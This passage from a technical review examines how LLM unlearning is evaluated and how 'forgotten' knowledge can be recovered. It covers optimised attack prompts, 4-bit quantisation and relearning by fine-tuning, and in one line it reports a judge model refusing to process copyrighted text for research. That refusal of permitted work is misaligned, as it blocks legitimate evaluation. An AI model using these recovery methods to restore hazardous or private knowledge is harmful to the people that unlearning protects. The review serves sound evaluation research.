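- *Equal step sizes.* The same optimiser should run both loops, so that swapping them doesn't change how far each goal can move the model.
- *Equal tuning.* Each version should get the same number of trial settings, judged on questions that the final test doesn't use.
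- *Equal forgetting.* Each run should stop when it has forgotten as much as the retrained model, and the comparison should then be of what it retains. Otherwise a different order might only pick a different compromise, as a change of weight would.

The number of seeds needed depends on the smallest difference that matters. If the standard deviation is 0.01, as for BLADE on Books, five runs of each version could be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.02. Detecting the 0.004 difference between BLADE and its version without an inner loop would take about 100 runs of each.

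With 20 trial settings and five final runs for each of the seven versions, the experiment needs 175 training runs. If each took as long as BLADE does on News, the total would be about 390 GPU-hours. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used about 450 GPU-hours for the training and evaluation in their paper, so an academic group could run this experiment.

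## Do benchmark scores show that the knowledge is gone?

A fair comparison of nested and single-loop methods also depends on what the scores measure. Some unlearning scores measure how closely a model behaves like one that never saw the forget set. Others measure how little of the forget set it reveals, and a method can do well on one kind and badly on the other. Neither kind directly measures what the weights contain. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes current evaluations as proxies that don't verify whether a model has lost its internal representation of the data.

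The confusion over benchmark scores comes partly from differing definitions of unlearning. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish three aims in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. In exact unlearning, the goal is a model identical to one retrained without the data to be forgotten. In approximate unlearning, the goal is a model statistically close to that retrained model, and in heuristic unlearning it is a model that won't produce the unwanted content. Each aim has its own tests, which makes methods hard to compare.

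### Resembling a retrained model or revealing less

The BLADE results show how far apart the aims can be. On the composite TOFU score that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues use, a model gains from high utility, and also from giving the correct forget answers a low probability and little word overlap. These are their results for the 1-billion-parameter model on the 10% task:

| Model | Utility | Probability of the correct answer | Word overlap | Composite score |
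|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.677 |
| RMU | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.691 |
| PDU | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.797 |
| BLADE | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.803 |

A method that reproduced the retrained model exactly would come fourth in this table. BLADE and the retrained model have almost the same utility, so BLADE's lead over the retrained model comes entirely from doing worse on the forget questions than a model that never saw the answers. BLADE's score is almost 0.81, the maximum possible at its level of utility, which would require perfect scores on the other two measures.

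The ranking changes if the aim is to match the retrained model. RMU is the only method in the full comparison that comes within 0.06 of that model on all three measures. The two models could still differ despite their similar averages, but on this evidence RMU is better at imitating retraining than BLADE, which is better at withholding answers.

BLADE, SimNPO and BLUR score higher than the retrained model (0.739) on MUSE Books. On News, the retrained model scores higher than every method, with 0.660 against 0.577 for PDU. This is because no method forgets as much of what the articles say while keeping as much of the rest. So a score above the retrained model's is a sign of over-forgetting, but a score below it can have several causes.

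Retraining a model to serve as a reference is usually too expensive when the knowledge comes from pretraining. A method that passes TOFU or MUSE has reversed recent fine-tuning, which may be easier than removing knowledge the model learned early and from many sources.

### What a high forget quality means

TOFU's forget quality is a score of the first kind. It comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the two models' truth ratios. Let $F_u(x)$ be the share of forget questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most $x$, and $F_r(x)$ the same share for the retrained model. The test finds the largest gap between the two,

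$$D=\max_x\,\lvert F_u(x)-F_r(x)\rvert.$$

Forget quality is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

A very low value is good evidence that the models differ. A high value only means that the test found no clear difference, and a small test can miss a large one. The same gap of ten percentage points gives very different results on the three TOFU tasks:

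| Task | Forget questions | Approximate forget quality | Above 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.99 | yes |
| 5% | 200 | 0.27 | yes |
| 10% | 400 | 0.04 | no |

Reisizadeh and colleagues report that NPO's forget quality falls from 0.40 on the 5% task to 0.08 on the 10% task. Both p-values correspond to a gap of about nine points between NPO and the retrained model, so NPO matches that model about equally well on both tasks, and its score falls because the 10% task has more questions. BLUR's scores of 0.80 and 0.91 correspond to gaps of about 6.5 and 4 points. BLUR is still closer to the retrained model, but by much less than the 10% scores of 0.08 and 0.91 suggest. The average truth ratios on that task are 0.63 for the retrained model, 0.64 for BLUR and 0.65 for NPO.

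The test also doesn't account for which ratio belongs to which question. If the retrained model has ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 on two questions and the unlearned model has 1.5 and 0.5, the two distributions match even though the ratios differ on both questions. An unlearned model could therefore retain some facts too well, over-forget others, and still pass.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues don't report forget quality, so it isn't known whether BLADE would pass.

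### Leaking membership by forgetting too much

MUSE's PrivLeak score also uses the retrained model as its reference. Let $A$ be the probability that a random text from the forget set looks less familiar to a model than a random text it never saw. With $A_u$ for the unlearned model and $A_r$ for the retrained one,

$$\text{PrivLeak}=100\times\frac{A_u-A_r}{A_r}.$$

BLUR scores 109.5 on News, where the ideal is zero. Since $A_u$ is a probability and can't exceed 1, this means that $A_r$ is at most about 0.477. NPO and NGDiff score 109.4 and 109.5, and three nearly identical values suggest that all three methods have hit the ceiling of $A_u=1$. On that assumption, the News scores in the BLUR paper convert as follows:

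| Model | PrivLeak | $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8 | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 0.48 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| SimNPO | 62.6 | 0.78 |
| BLUR–NPO | 109.5 | 1.00 |

After BLUR, an observer can identify the forget set as reliably as with the original model, because the model now predicts those articles unusually badly instead of unusually well. Reisizadeh and colleagues list the absence of such traces among their four criteria for success, but they count only the memory scores when they claim that BLUR beats every baseline on all measures of unlearning.

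The table also shows why a score near zero isn't enough. Gradient ascent comes closest to the ideal because it has destroyed the model. Its $A$ is 0.50, as expected from a model that can't tell any two articles apart.

On Books, even the direction of the score is doubtful. Every unlearned model scores between −20.6 and −30.3, which would normally indicate too little forgetting. But this includes the model ruined by gradient ascent, which scores −23.6 and has nothing left to leak. The unseen comparison text probably differs from the novels in some other way, so that even a retrained model responds differently to the two.

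Toufikuzzaman and colleagues apply a similar score to TOFU that combines several membership attacks, but they give no formula for it. BLADE scores 88.4, 50.5 and 56.5 on the three tasks. They treat positive values as a sign that nothing has leaked. They acknowledge that a high positive value nominally means over-forgetting, but argue that BLADE's good retention shows "clean forgetting" instead.

Retention scores don't answer this concern, because they measure whether the model still knows other things, while PrivLeak measures whether the forgotten records stand out. A model can answer every retained question correctly and still react to a deleted record in a way that reveals it was trained on that record. BLADE's PrivLeak score isn't the closest to zero on any of the three tasks. PDU is closer on the first two, with −39.3 and 4.9, and RMU is closer on the third, with 23.1. Such leaks matter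 a great deal for medical records but not much for hazardous knowledge, where nobody needs to hide what the model once learned.

### Word overlap and language-model judges

Word overlap can miss a correct answer and reward a wrong one. One TOFU question asks for the gender of a fictitious author, and the expected answer is "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is male." A model that answers "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is female" reproduces four of the five words in order and scores 80% on recall. A model that answers "He was a man" reveals the fact and scores zero. A retrained model tends to repeat the wording of the question, which helps explain its overlap of 0.38 with answers it never saw. BLADE's overlap is only 0.04, partly because it often answers forget questions with meaningless tokens.

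The language-model judge that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used to catch paraphrases rated leakage on forget questions from 0 (none) to 2 (full), and accuracy and fluency on retain questions also from 0 to 2. The score doesn't include fluency on forget questions, so BLADE's meaningless tokens don't lower its score. The judge in Entesari and colleagues' tests gave PDU lower scores for incoherent forget answers, so the two groups' judges don't measure the same thing.

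The judge gives high leakage ratings even to models that never saw the forget data. On KnowUnDo, the retrained models average 0.96 for copyright and 0.95 for privacy, almost half the maximum. The ratings might be too harsh, or the questions might reveal part of the answer. One copyright question is about what would happen if a group of characters in *The Hunger Games* underwent a moral transformation, and the expected answer begins by repeating that they do. Any sensible reply would overlap with it in meaning. BLADE scores 0.04 on the copyright questions, so this is another case where an unlearned model reveals far less than a retrained model would.

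The choice of judge can also affect the results. For the copyright questions, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used Opus 4.6 because the newer Opus 4.7 refused to process copyrighted text. Their prompt for retained knowledge tells the judge that the model has gone through unlearning. That could shift all the ratings, though it shouldn't favour one method over another. They don't report how well the judge agrees with human raters.

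Scores based on a judge's ratings and on word overlap can differ greatly for the same model. The version of BLADE with NPO as its forget loss, which could still recite the novels, had a composite score of only 0.009 but scored 0.495 on the judge's ratings.

### One answer or many

A chatbot usually chooses its words at random according to their probabilities, so users can get different answers to the same question. Many tests use only the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. Suppose a model gives a wrong phone number 51% of the time and the right one 49% of the time. The test would record only the wrong number, but almost half of users would get the right one.

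Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, therefore propose sampling many answers and calculating a statistical bound on the risk of a leak. If a model leaks with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one leak in $n$ answers is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each answer has a probability $p=0.01$ of leaking the information, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one leak. A tester who sees no leak in 100 answers can conclude with 95% confidence only that $p$ is below about 3%. After 1,000 answers without a leak, that limit falls to about 0.3%. A provider with millions of users would need a much lower limit if the information were a home address.

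Sampling also counts lucky guesses as leaks. A model with no information about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti will still give his gender correctly about half the time, so the leak rate is only meaningful when compared with the retrained model's rate.

### Small changes to the questions

*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu et al., 2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024. Of these, 82% tested models with one set of questions about what to forget and another about what to retain, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP. In both benchmarks the two sets are largely unrelated, so a method can score well by detecting which set a question comes from.

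Thaker and colleagues tested this by putting one TOFU question about a forgotten author and one about a retained author into the same prompt. A retrained model invents an answer to the first and gets the second right. A method that trains the model to prefer refusals often refused both questions. ECO, which uses a classifier to spot forget questions and then garbles them, also tended to refuse both, though in one example it answered both correctly and so leaked the forgotten name. Gradient ascent was more stable, although its answers to retained questions were worse to begin with. An ordinary user could easily ask about two authors at once, as these prompts did, without intending an attack.

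One test on WMDP took the harmless questions that measure retention and replaced a wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget data. The correct option stayed, and the original model generally did slightly better than before. The model unlearned with RMU lost about 28 points of accuracy, which brought it close to guessing. A single hazardous term is probably enough to trigger the scrambling that RMU trains into the model, which then disrupts how it processes the whole question.

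BLUR–RMU uses the same losses, so it may have the same weakness despite its good MMLU score, but Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report a test of this kind.

### High scores without any unlearning

Thaker and colleagues also nearly solved TOFU with a text filter that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The filter searches each question and answer for the full name of a forgotten author and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with an apology. It blocked every forget question on the 1% and 5% tasks and 99.7% on the 10% task, and it blocked none of the retained questions.

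By BLADE's composite score, this filter would be the best method on the 1-billion-parameter model. It would combine the original model's utility of about 0.60 with near-perfect scores for blocking the answers, giving a harmonic mean of about 0.82. BLADE's best result with that model is 0.81. The filter wouldn't score well on forget quality, because a fixed apology looks nothing like a retrained model's answers. Scores that measure only how little a model reveals can't distinguish removing knowledge from blocking it.

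The filter works because the names in TOFU's forget and retain sets hardly overlap. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues measured the percentage of names in either set that appear in both. It is between 0.6% and 4.7% for the TOFU tasks, 19% for MUSE News and 54% for KnowUnDo's privacy data. A name filter would fail on the privacy data, so a good result there is better evidence of how well the method works.

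ECO's classifier relied on another shortcut in WMDP. The testing software puts a sentence naming the subject before every question, and the names of the harmless subjects tend to contain the word "college". The classifier had learned to use that word as a cue. Without the sentence, it was right only 37% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

### Tests that add knowledge

Evaluations can also make a good method look bad. Many tests train or prompt an unlearned model to see whether the knowledge returns, but Feng and colleagues warn that the training or prompts may supply the knowledge.

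Researchers turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each fictitious author, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it had never seen any of the authors. Training on some questions still made it significantly better at questions about other authors. The authors are unrelated, so the model must have picked up some pattern in the questions, perhaps a difference in style between right and wrong options. If an unlearned model improves in the same way after a little training, that doesn't prove it had kept the facts.

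As with the relearning attack on BLUR, the missing control is a retrained model that gets the same training. The unlearned model's improvement counts against the method only to the extent that it exceeds the retrained model's.

Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about optimised prompts. One earlier study used 100-token prompts to raise accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to about 55%. Storing that many correct answers would take about 1,430 bits, and a 100-token prompt can hold about 1,500, so in principle the prompt itself could contain the answers. To test this, Feng and colleagues optimised a prompt on a small model that had memorised the WMDP answers, then gave the prompt to a copy that hadn't. The copy's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

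This evidence is weaker than it looks. The optimiser used only seven of the questions, so the prompt probably doesn't contain answers to the other thousand or more. It may instead have helped the model use knowledge it already had, or exploit patterns in the options. The experiment does show that a prompt can raise the score of a model that hasn't undergone unlearning, so a higher score alone doesn't mean that unlearning has failed.

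### The format of the answer

An unlearned model's benchmark score can depend on how the model has to answer. Feng and colleagues tested an unlearned model on the WMDP biology questions with one optimised prompt and scored it in two ways. It was right 53.9% of the time when they took the letter with the highest probability as its answer, and 26.3% of the time when it had to write out the answer.

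They also compared RMU and NPO by measuring how often a short piece of added text could make a model give the correct answer. When the model only had to choose among the four letters, both methods reduced the success rate slightly. When the correct letter had to be the most likely of all possible tokens, both reduced it a lot. When the model had to write the answer, RMU usually reduced it, while NPO tended to increase it above the original model's rate. Which method ranks higher could therefore depend on the answer format a benchmark uses.

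Pal (2025) reviewed twelve methods on WMDP in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* and similarly concluded that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success and misses how the model behaves when it writes freely. The WMDP results for BLUR are all multiple-choice scores. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others, and can even reinforce harmful content in them.

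Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers report leakage in several formats and state how much information their tests could have added. They also suggest testing for memorisation. They warn that finding a memorised passage shows that unlearning has failed, but failing to find one doesn't show that it worked, because the information may still be there in a form that the test doesn't reach.

OpenUnlearning, the benchmark behind many of these comparisons, also tests the metrics. Its developers trained some models with the target knowledge and others without it, then checked how well each metric distinguished the two groups. Passing this test is a sensible minimum requirement, but a metric that passes could still miss knowledge that an unlearned model retains without showing it.

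### The choice of forget set

In TOFU's 5% task, a model must forget ten of the 200 authors. There are about $2\times10^{16}$ ways to choose ten authors, and the benchmark tests only one of them. A good score on that set doesn't guarantee a good score on the next deletion request.

Some forget sets are harder to unlearn than others. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* cites a study of gradient ascent that compared forget data similar to the model's other training data with forget data distinct from it. The model forgot similar data faster but lost much more of its general ability. Distinct data took more steps to forget but gave better results. The random split in MUSE News makes the forget and retain articles as similar as possible, while TOFU's invented authors have little in common, so the two benchmarks test opposite ends of this range.

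Researchers can also search for the hardest set. Fan, Liu and colleagues, some of whom later developed SimNPO, did this for image models in *Challenging Forgets* (2024), using a bilevel problem with the roles divided differently from those in BLUR or BLADE. The lower level carries out the unlearning, and the upper level chooses what to unlearn. Let $w_i$ be 1 if example $i$ is in the forget set and 0 if it isn't, and let $\theta(w)$ be the model after unlearning that set. For a forget set of fixed size, the search is essentially

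$$\min_w\;\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta(w)),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss on example $i$. A low loss after unlearning means that the model still handles the examples well, so the minimum is the set on which the method fails most badly. Trying every set is impossible, but if the weights can take any value between 0 and 1, an algorithm can improve them step by step. Methods that look good on random forget sets can do much worse on the sets that such a search finds.

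A worst-case result should still be compared with the result for a model retrained without the selected examples. The search tends to select examples that the unlearned model still gets right, and some of these may be so typical that a model would get them right without having seen them. Ten photographs of ordinary cats, for example, are hard to forget because thousands of similar ones remain in the training data. The method has failed only if it does worse than retraining does on the same set.

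For language models, an equivalent search would have to run an unlearning method repeatedly, and none of the papers on BLUR, OFMU or BLADE reports such a search. The sets that providers are asked to delete may not be random either. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* that attackers can choose deletion requests to manipulate the resulting model.

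## Can the forgotten knowledge be recovered?

A model that scores badly on the forget set may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have stopped using it. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of thirteen unlearning methods, points out that methods which change the weights assume a model's answers to held-out questions are enough to show what it still knows. Researchers test this assumption by trying to recover the knowledge. Depending on the test, they can question the model, compress its weights, or train it further.

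### Asking in a different way

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tried three kinds of query on models that had unlearned TOFU authors. They reworded the questions, added fixed phrases that press the model to answer, and added 20 tokens that an automatic search had chosen to make the correct answer more likely. An attack using added phrases or tokens succeeds if the word overlap between the output and the correct answer exceeds about one half. The table shows results for the 1-billion-parameter model. Each cell covers the tasks of forgetting 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors, and the last two columns give the average word overlap.

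| Model | Success with fixed phrases | Success with searched tokens | Overlap, plain question | Overlap, searched tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | 2.5 / 2.2 / 2.6% | 0 / 8 / 8% | 0.04 / 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.21 / 0.15 |
| PDU | 8.7 / 6.2 / 2.6% | 4 / 8 / 4% | 0.31 / 0.21 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.22 / 0.14 |
| BLUR–NPO | 40.0 / 28.2 / 8.7% | 16 / 36 / 12% | 0.59 / 0.41 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.38 / 0.24 |
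| Retrained | – | – | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.38 | – |

BLADE resists the fixed phrases best on the two smaller tasks. The paper claims that BLADE leads on all three, but on the largest task PDU ties with it and NPO does slightly better, at 2.0%. The test with searched tokens doesn't distinguish BLADE from PDU. It used 25 questions, and the two methods never differ by more than one question, or four percentage points.

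BLUR's high rates mostly reflect knowledge that it had not suppressed. On the 1% task, the BLUR model's answers to direct questions still have an overlap of 0.59 with the correct answers. BLUR's low rate on the 10% task isn't a success, because that model had lost most of its general ability.

The searched tokens look like a weak attack. They lower BLUR's overlap on every task and roughly halve PDU's on the smallest task, so they seem to disrupt these models' answers more than they recover forgotten knowledge. This comparison is rough because the figures without the attack cover all the forget questions and five seeds. The tokens raise BLADE's overlap to 0.21 at most, but a retrained model that never learned the answers reaches 0.38 without an attack. Some of a retrained model's answers would probably also pass the threshold for success, but Toufikuzzaman and colleagues give no attack results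 for one, so the success rates have no baseline.

They describe all these attacks as black-box, meaning that the attacker sees only the model's outputs, but the token search uses the model's gradients and so needs its weights. A success would also be hard to interpret, because the 20 tokens could encode a short answer, as with the longer prompts that Feng and colleagues studied.

For the reworded questions, the paper reports only a composite of resistance and utility, and it omits BLUR. BLADE scores 0.851, 0.848 and 0.846 on the three tasks with the smaller model, against 0.827, 0.828 and 0.846 for PDU. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PDU leads on the two larger tasks (0.889 and 0.888, against 0.876 and 0.872). If resistance were perfect and utility unchanged, BLADE would score about 0.88 on those two tasks and PDU about 0.90. Both methods are within 0.01 of these maximum scores, so PDU's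 lead comes from its higher utility.

Even good resistance to a fixed list of prompts is weak evidence that knowledge has been removed, because another prompt may recover it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, cite two earlier examples. RMU withstood many automated attacks, but people later broke through with manually written prompts. After an early attempt to make a model unlearn Harry Potter, researchers could recover information by changing the format of the questions.

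### Rounding the weights

Knowledge can also return without an attacker. People who run a model on modest hardware often store its weights with fewer bits, a form of compression called quantisation. The simplest version rounds each weight $w$ in a block to the nearest point on a grid,

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied this to unlearned models. (Their first author is not the Zhang who introduced NPO.) Across the methods that include a retain loss, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding.

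The table shows some of their results on MUSE News, before and after 4-bit rounding.

| Model | Verbatim memory | Knowledge of forget set | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 34.2 → 47.7 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 48.2 |
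| NPO alone | 0.0 → 16.2 | 0.0 → 25.4 | 0.0 → 27.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

The rounded original and retrained models provide a scale. If $s_u$, $s_o$ and $s_r$ are the scores of the unlearned, original and retrained models after the same treatment, the share of the knowledge that came back is

$$R=\frac{s_u-s_r}{s_o-s_r}.$$

For NPO with a retain loss, $R$ is 94% for verbatim memory and 84% for knowledge. For GradDiff it is 41% and 77%.

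This is unusually clear evidence of suppression. Rounding to the nearest grid point uses no text, so it can't have taught the model anything about the articles. The retrained model's scores barely change, so rounding doesn't raise these scores in general. The fifth row is the most surprising. NPO without a retain loss seemed to have wrecked the model, which scored zero on everything, yet rounding brought back about half of the original model's retained knowledge and some of what it was supposed to forget.

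Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning uses small learning rates to protect the rest of the model. The rate on MUSE is $10^{-5}$, compared with $3\times10^{-4}$ for the original training of Llama 3 8B. The unlearned weights therefore stay close to the original ones, and both sets round to nearly the same values.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8 and unlearning moves another weight by 0.001. The 4-bit grid has steps of 0.1, so if the second weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, it has a 1% chance of rounding to a different grid point after the move. On the 8-bit grid, which has steps of 0.00625, the chance is 16%. This fits the finding that 8-bit rounding had almost no effect on forgetting.

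The explanation is incomplete, though. In the 4-bit case, the one weight in a hundred that switches moves by a full step, a hundred times as far as unlearning had moved it, so the average change over many weights stays about the same. But rounding destroys the coordination between the changes, because it replaces many small ones with a few large, scattered ones. It is hard to predict how much forgetting survives this without testing it.

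Two other 4-bit methods, which use samples of general text to adjust the rounding, gave almost the same results. Zhang and colleagues then tried larger learning rates and limited the updates to the parts of the network with the largest forget gradients. On MUSE Books, rounding had brought the verbatim score of NPO with a retain loss back up to 66.0. With these changes, the verbatim score stayed at zero after rounding, and the score for knowledge of the novels was 24.4, almost the same as the rounded retrained model's 24.1.

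With GradDiff, the repair also cut a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2 and a factual recall score from 6.7 to zero. Zhang and colleagues warn that the repair is very sensitive to its settings.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report no compression test for BLADE, PDU or BLUR. They ran BLUR on MUSE with learning rates of $10^{-5}$ and $2.5\times10^{-5}$, close to the rate at which the problem appeared. If BLADE's adapters stay separate and at full precision, rounding the frozen weights does not change the adapters. If the developer first merges the adapters into those weights, as a duty to delete would require, rounding could undo small changes in the same way.

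### Training on the forget set

A tester who can fine-tune the model has a much stronger attack. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned TOFU models for one pass over the forget set. BLADE's composite score fell by 69% on average over both model sizes and all three tasks, and PDU's fell by 61%. If we apply these percentages to their average scores in the main experiments, BLADE falls from 0.82 to roughly 0.25 and PDU from 0.78 to roughly 0.30. SimNPO scored about 0.25 on the smaller model without any attack, because it had hardly unlearned anything.

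The test used one seed, so the difference between BLADE and PDU may not be meaningful. The composite score also doesn't show whether a model recovered forgotten knowledge or lost utility. A score of 0.30 could come from a model with a utility of 0.6 that gives the forgotten answers a probability of 0.8 and whose output has an overlap of 0.7 with them. It could also come from a model that recovered nothing and whose utility dropped to 0.125. The first is more likely after one gentle pass, but separate scores would have shown which occurred.

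A larger difficulty, as with the relearning attack on BLUR, is that the attack itself teaches the answers.

Some researchers limit the attack so that it teaches the model less new information. Deeb and Roger place in this group Łucki and colleagues' *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* and a study of targeted relearning by Hu and colleagues, since retitled *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024). Hu and colleagues consider an attacker who either has the weights or uses a provider's fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights private isn't a complete defence. The attacker tries to make the model produce relevant text that the unlearned model would not give when asked.

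They illustrate the mechanism with a simplified example about pairs of keywords. If two keywords occur together often enough in the data, training the model on one can bring back the other. The attack data can therefore help restore an answer that it doesn't contain.

In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) summarise this line of work, including a study of model tampering by Che and colleagues. They conclude that training on a few forgotten samples, or on texts about related subjects, can substantially reverse unlearning. They add that fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose often weakens it too. Defences against relearning mostly delay it.

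Keeping a fine-tuning attack short reduces the risk that the attack itself teaches the model the knowledge, but we still don't know how fast recovery must be to suggest that the model had kept the knowledge. If a model recovers its accuracy in 50 steps, the result means little until we know how many steps a model without the knowledge would need.

### Which controls make recovery informative

Suppose a developer makes a model forget the birth years of 500 fictional people. A tester asks four-option questions about 100 of them, so guessing scores 25%. In one attack the tester trains the model on those same 100 facts, and in a second attack on the remaining 400. The accuracies below are invented.

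| Model | No attack | Trained on the 100 tested facts | Trained on the other 400 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 99 | 95 |
| Retrained | 25 | 70 | 28 |
| Unlearned A | 25 | 90 | 81 |
| Unlearned B | 25 | 72 | 29 |

In the first attack, Model B regains 47 of the 70 points it had lost. The retrained model gains 45 points from the same training, so nearly all of B's improvement is new learning. By the formula for $R$, B recovered 7% and A recovered 69%. Without the retrained model for comparison, both unlearned models would appear to have kept the knowledge they were meant to forget.

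The second attack separates the two models better. The 400 training facts contain nothing about the 100 tested ones, so the training can restore a habit of answering but can't supply the answers. Model A reaches 81%, which gives $R=79\%$. Model B is one point above the retrained model, well within the sampling error of about four and a half points. This attack can also run for longer, whereas training for long enough on the tested facts brings every model close to 100% and makes the comparison useless.

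The tester has to tune the attack equally hard on every model, with a separate search over the same range of settings for each. If the tester instead finds the learning rate that best recovers model A's forgotten knowledge and reuses it on the retrained model, the retrained model might learn badly and reach only 45% in the first attack. $R$ for model A would then rise from 69% to 83%, although A itself has not changed.

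As with tests for memorisation, a negative result doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. A different method or a larger budget might still recover model B's birth years.

### Testing on facts the attacker never saw

Deeb and Roger carried out the second kind of attack on real models. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

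$$I\bigl(U(\theta);Y\bigr)=0,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the two. In plain words, the final weights would have come out the same, apart from random variation, if the correct answer had been the other one.

Over-forgetting fails this standard. If gradient ascent makes a model rate 1948 as much less likely than 1949, anyone who knows the model has been through unlearning can infer that 1948 is the right answer. The uniform outputs that PDU and BLADE aim for are a better target because they don't depend on which answer was correct, though they don't show that the weights no longer contain the answer.

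Nobody can calculate this quantity for an LLM, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They divide a set of independent facts into five groups of 157, unlearn all five, fine-tune the model on four and test it on the fifth. They unlearn from plain text but use multiple-choice questions for the fine-tuning and the test, so a method can't succeed by suppressing the facts in only one format.

The experiments used gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. Three of the datasets cover knowledge learned in pretraining: the years of historical events, exam questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. On all three, when unlearning had reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%, fine-tuning brought the unlearned models back to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

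The ratio slightly overstates the attack's success because it includes lucky guesses. For instance, if guessing scores 25%, the original model 60%, and the unlearned model 53% after the attack, the ratio is 88%, but the attack has recovered only 80% of the accuracy above guessing. Even after this correction, most of the knowledge was still there.

Bilevel methods are meant to manage the conflict between forgetting and retention better, which might not prevent the knowledge from being recovered. Deeb and Roger varied the weight on retention in RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and the attack still restored most of the forgotten years. It often succeeded even without any retain loss, when forgetting had no competing goal.

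#### Knowledge that came from fine-tuning

The fourth dataset consists of random birth years for random names, which the researchers first had to teach the model. RMU's recovery rate was still high on this dataset, but the rates for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers were lower, at under 35%.

That may mean almost nothing was left to find. Deeb and Roger also ran the attack on a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its accuracy reached at most 31.2%. This was the highest of many readings, from six learning rates and six passes through the data, so it may be little more than guessing. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% puts the unlearned models within a few points of one that never learned the facts.

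This somewhat supports the doubt about TOFU, MUSE and KnowUnDo, which all test fine-tuned knowledge, but Deeb and Roger tried only one dataset of this kind.

The compression results show that recently learned knowledge isn't always easy to remove. The MUSE models had also learned the articles by fine-tuning, but gradient difference left most of that knowledge recoverable by rounding. The two studies differ in data, training settings and method of attack. Running both attacks on the same models would show which difference matters.

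#### How far to trust the test

Deeb and Roger checked whether their test could find hidden knowledge that was certainly there. They taught a model the birthdays while the second half of its layers was frozen, then made it unlearn some of them while the first half was frozen. The knowledge must have been in the first half, which unlearning did not change. After unlearning, accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and was 82% on the birthdays to be retained. Fine-tuning on some of the forgotten birthdays brought accuracy on the other forgotten ones back up to 83%.

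The test could still miss knowledge if each fact were hidden in a separate place in the model, because recovering one fact would then not help recover the others. It also requires facts that can't be inferred from one another. Deeb and Roger admit that it can't be used for an ability such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent pieces.

Unlike the tests with birthdays, tests of recovering hazardous knowledge lack a control model that never learned the subject. Fine-tuning on some WMDP questions may teach a model patterns that help it answer the rest, as Feng and colleagues saw with TOFU, so a higher score doesn't necessarily show that the model recovered forgotten knowledge. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained would be a natural comparison.

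### The choice of optimiser

If the durability of forgetting depends on where in weight space a model ends up, the choice of optimiser may matter as much as the loss. Lang and colleagues kept the ordinary weighted sum, changed only the optimiser, and found that cruder optimisers often made forgetting more durable.

The first experiment compared four optimisers, using NPO to unlearn on MUSE and then rounding the model weights to 4 bits. Before rounding, the unlearned models had similar scores. After rounding, the most knowledge returned with Sophia, which uses curvature information, and less returned with Adam, the standard optimiser. Even less returned with a version of Adam that keeps only the sign of each update.

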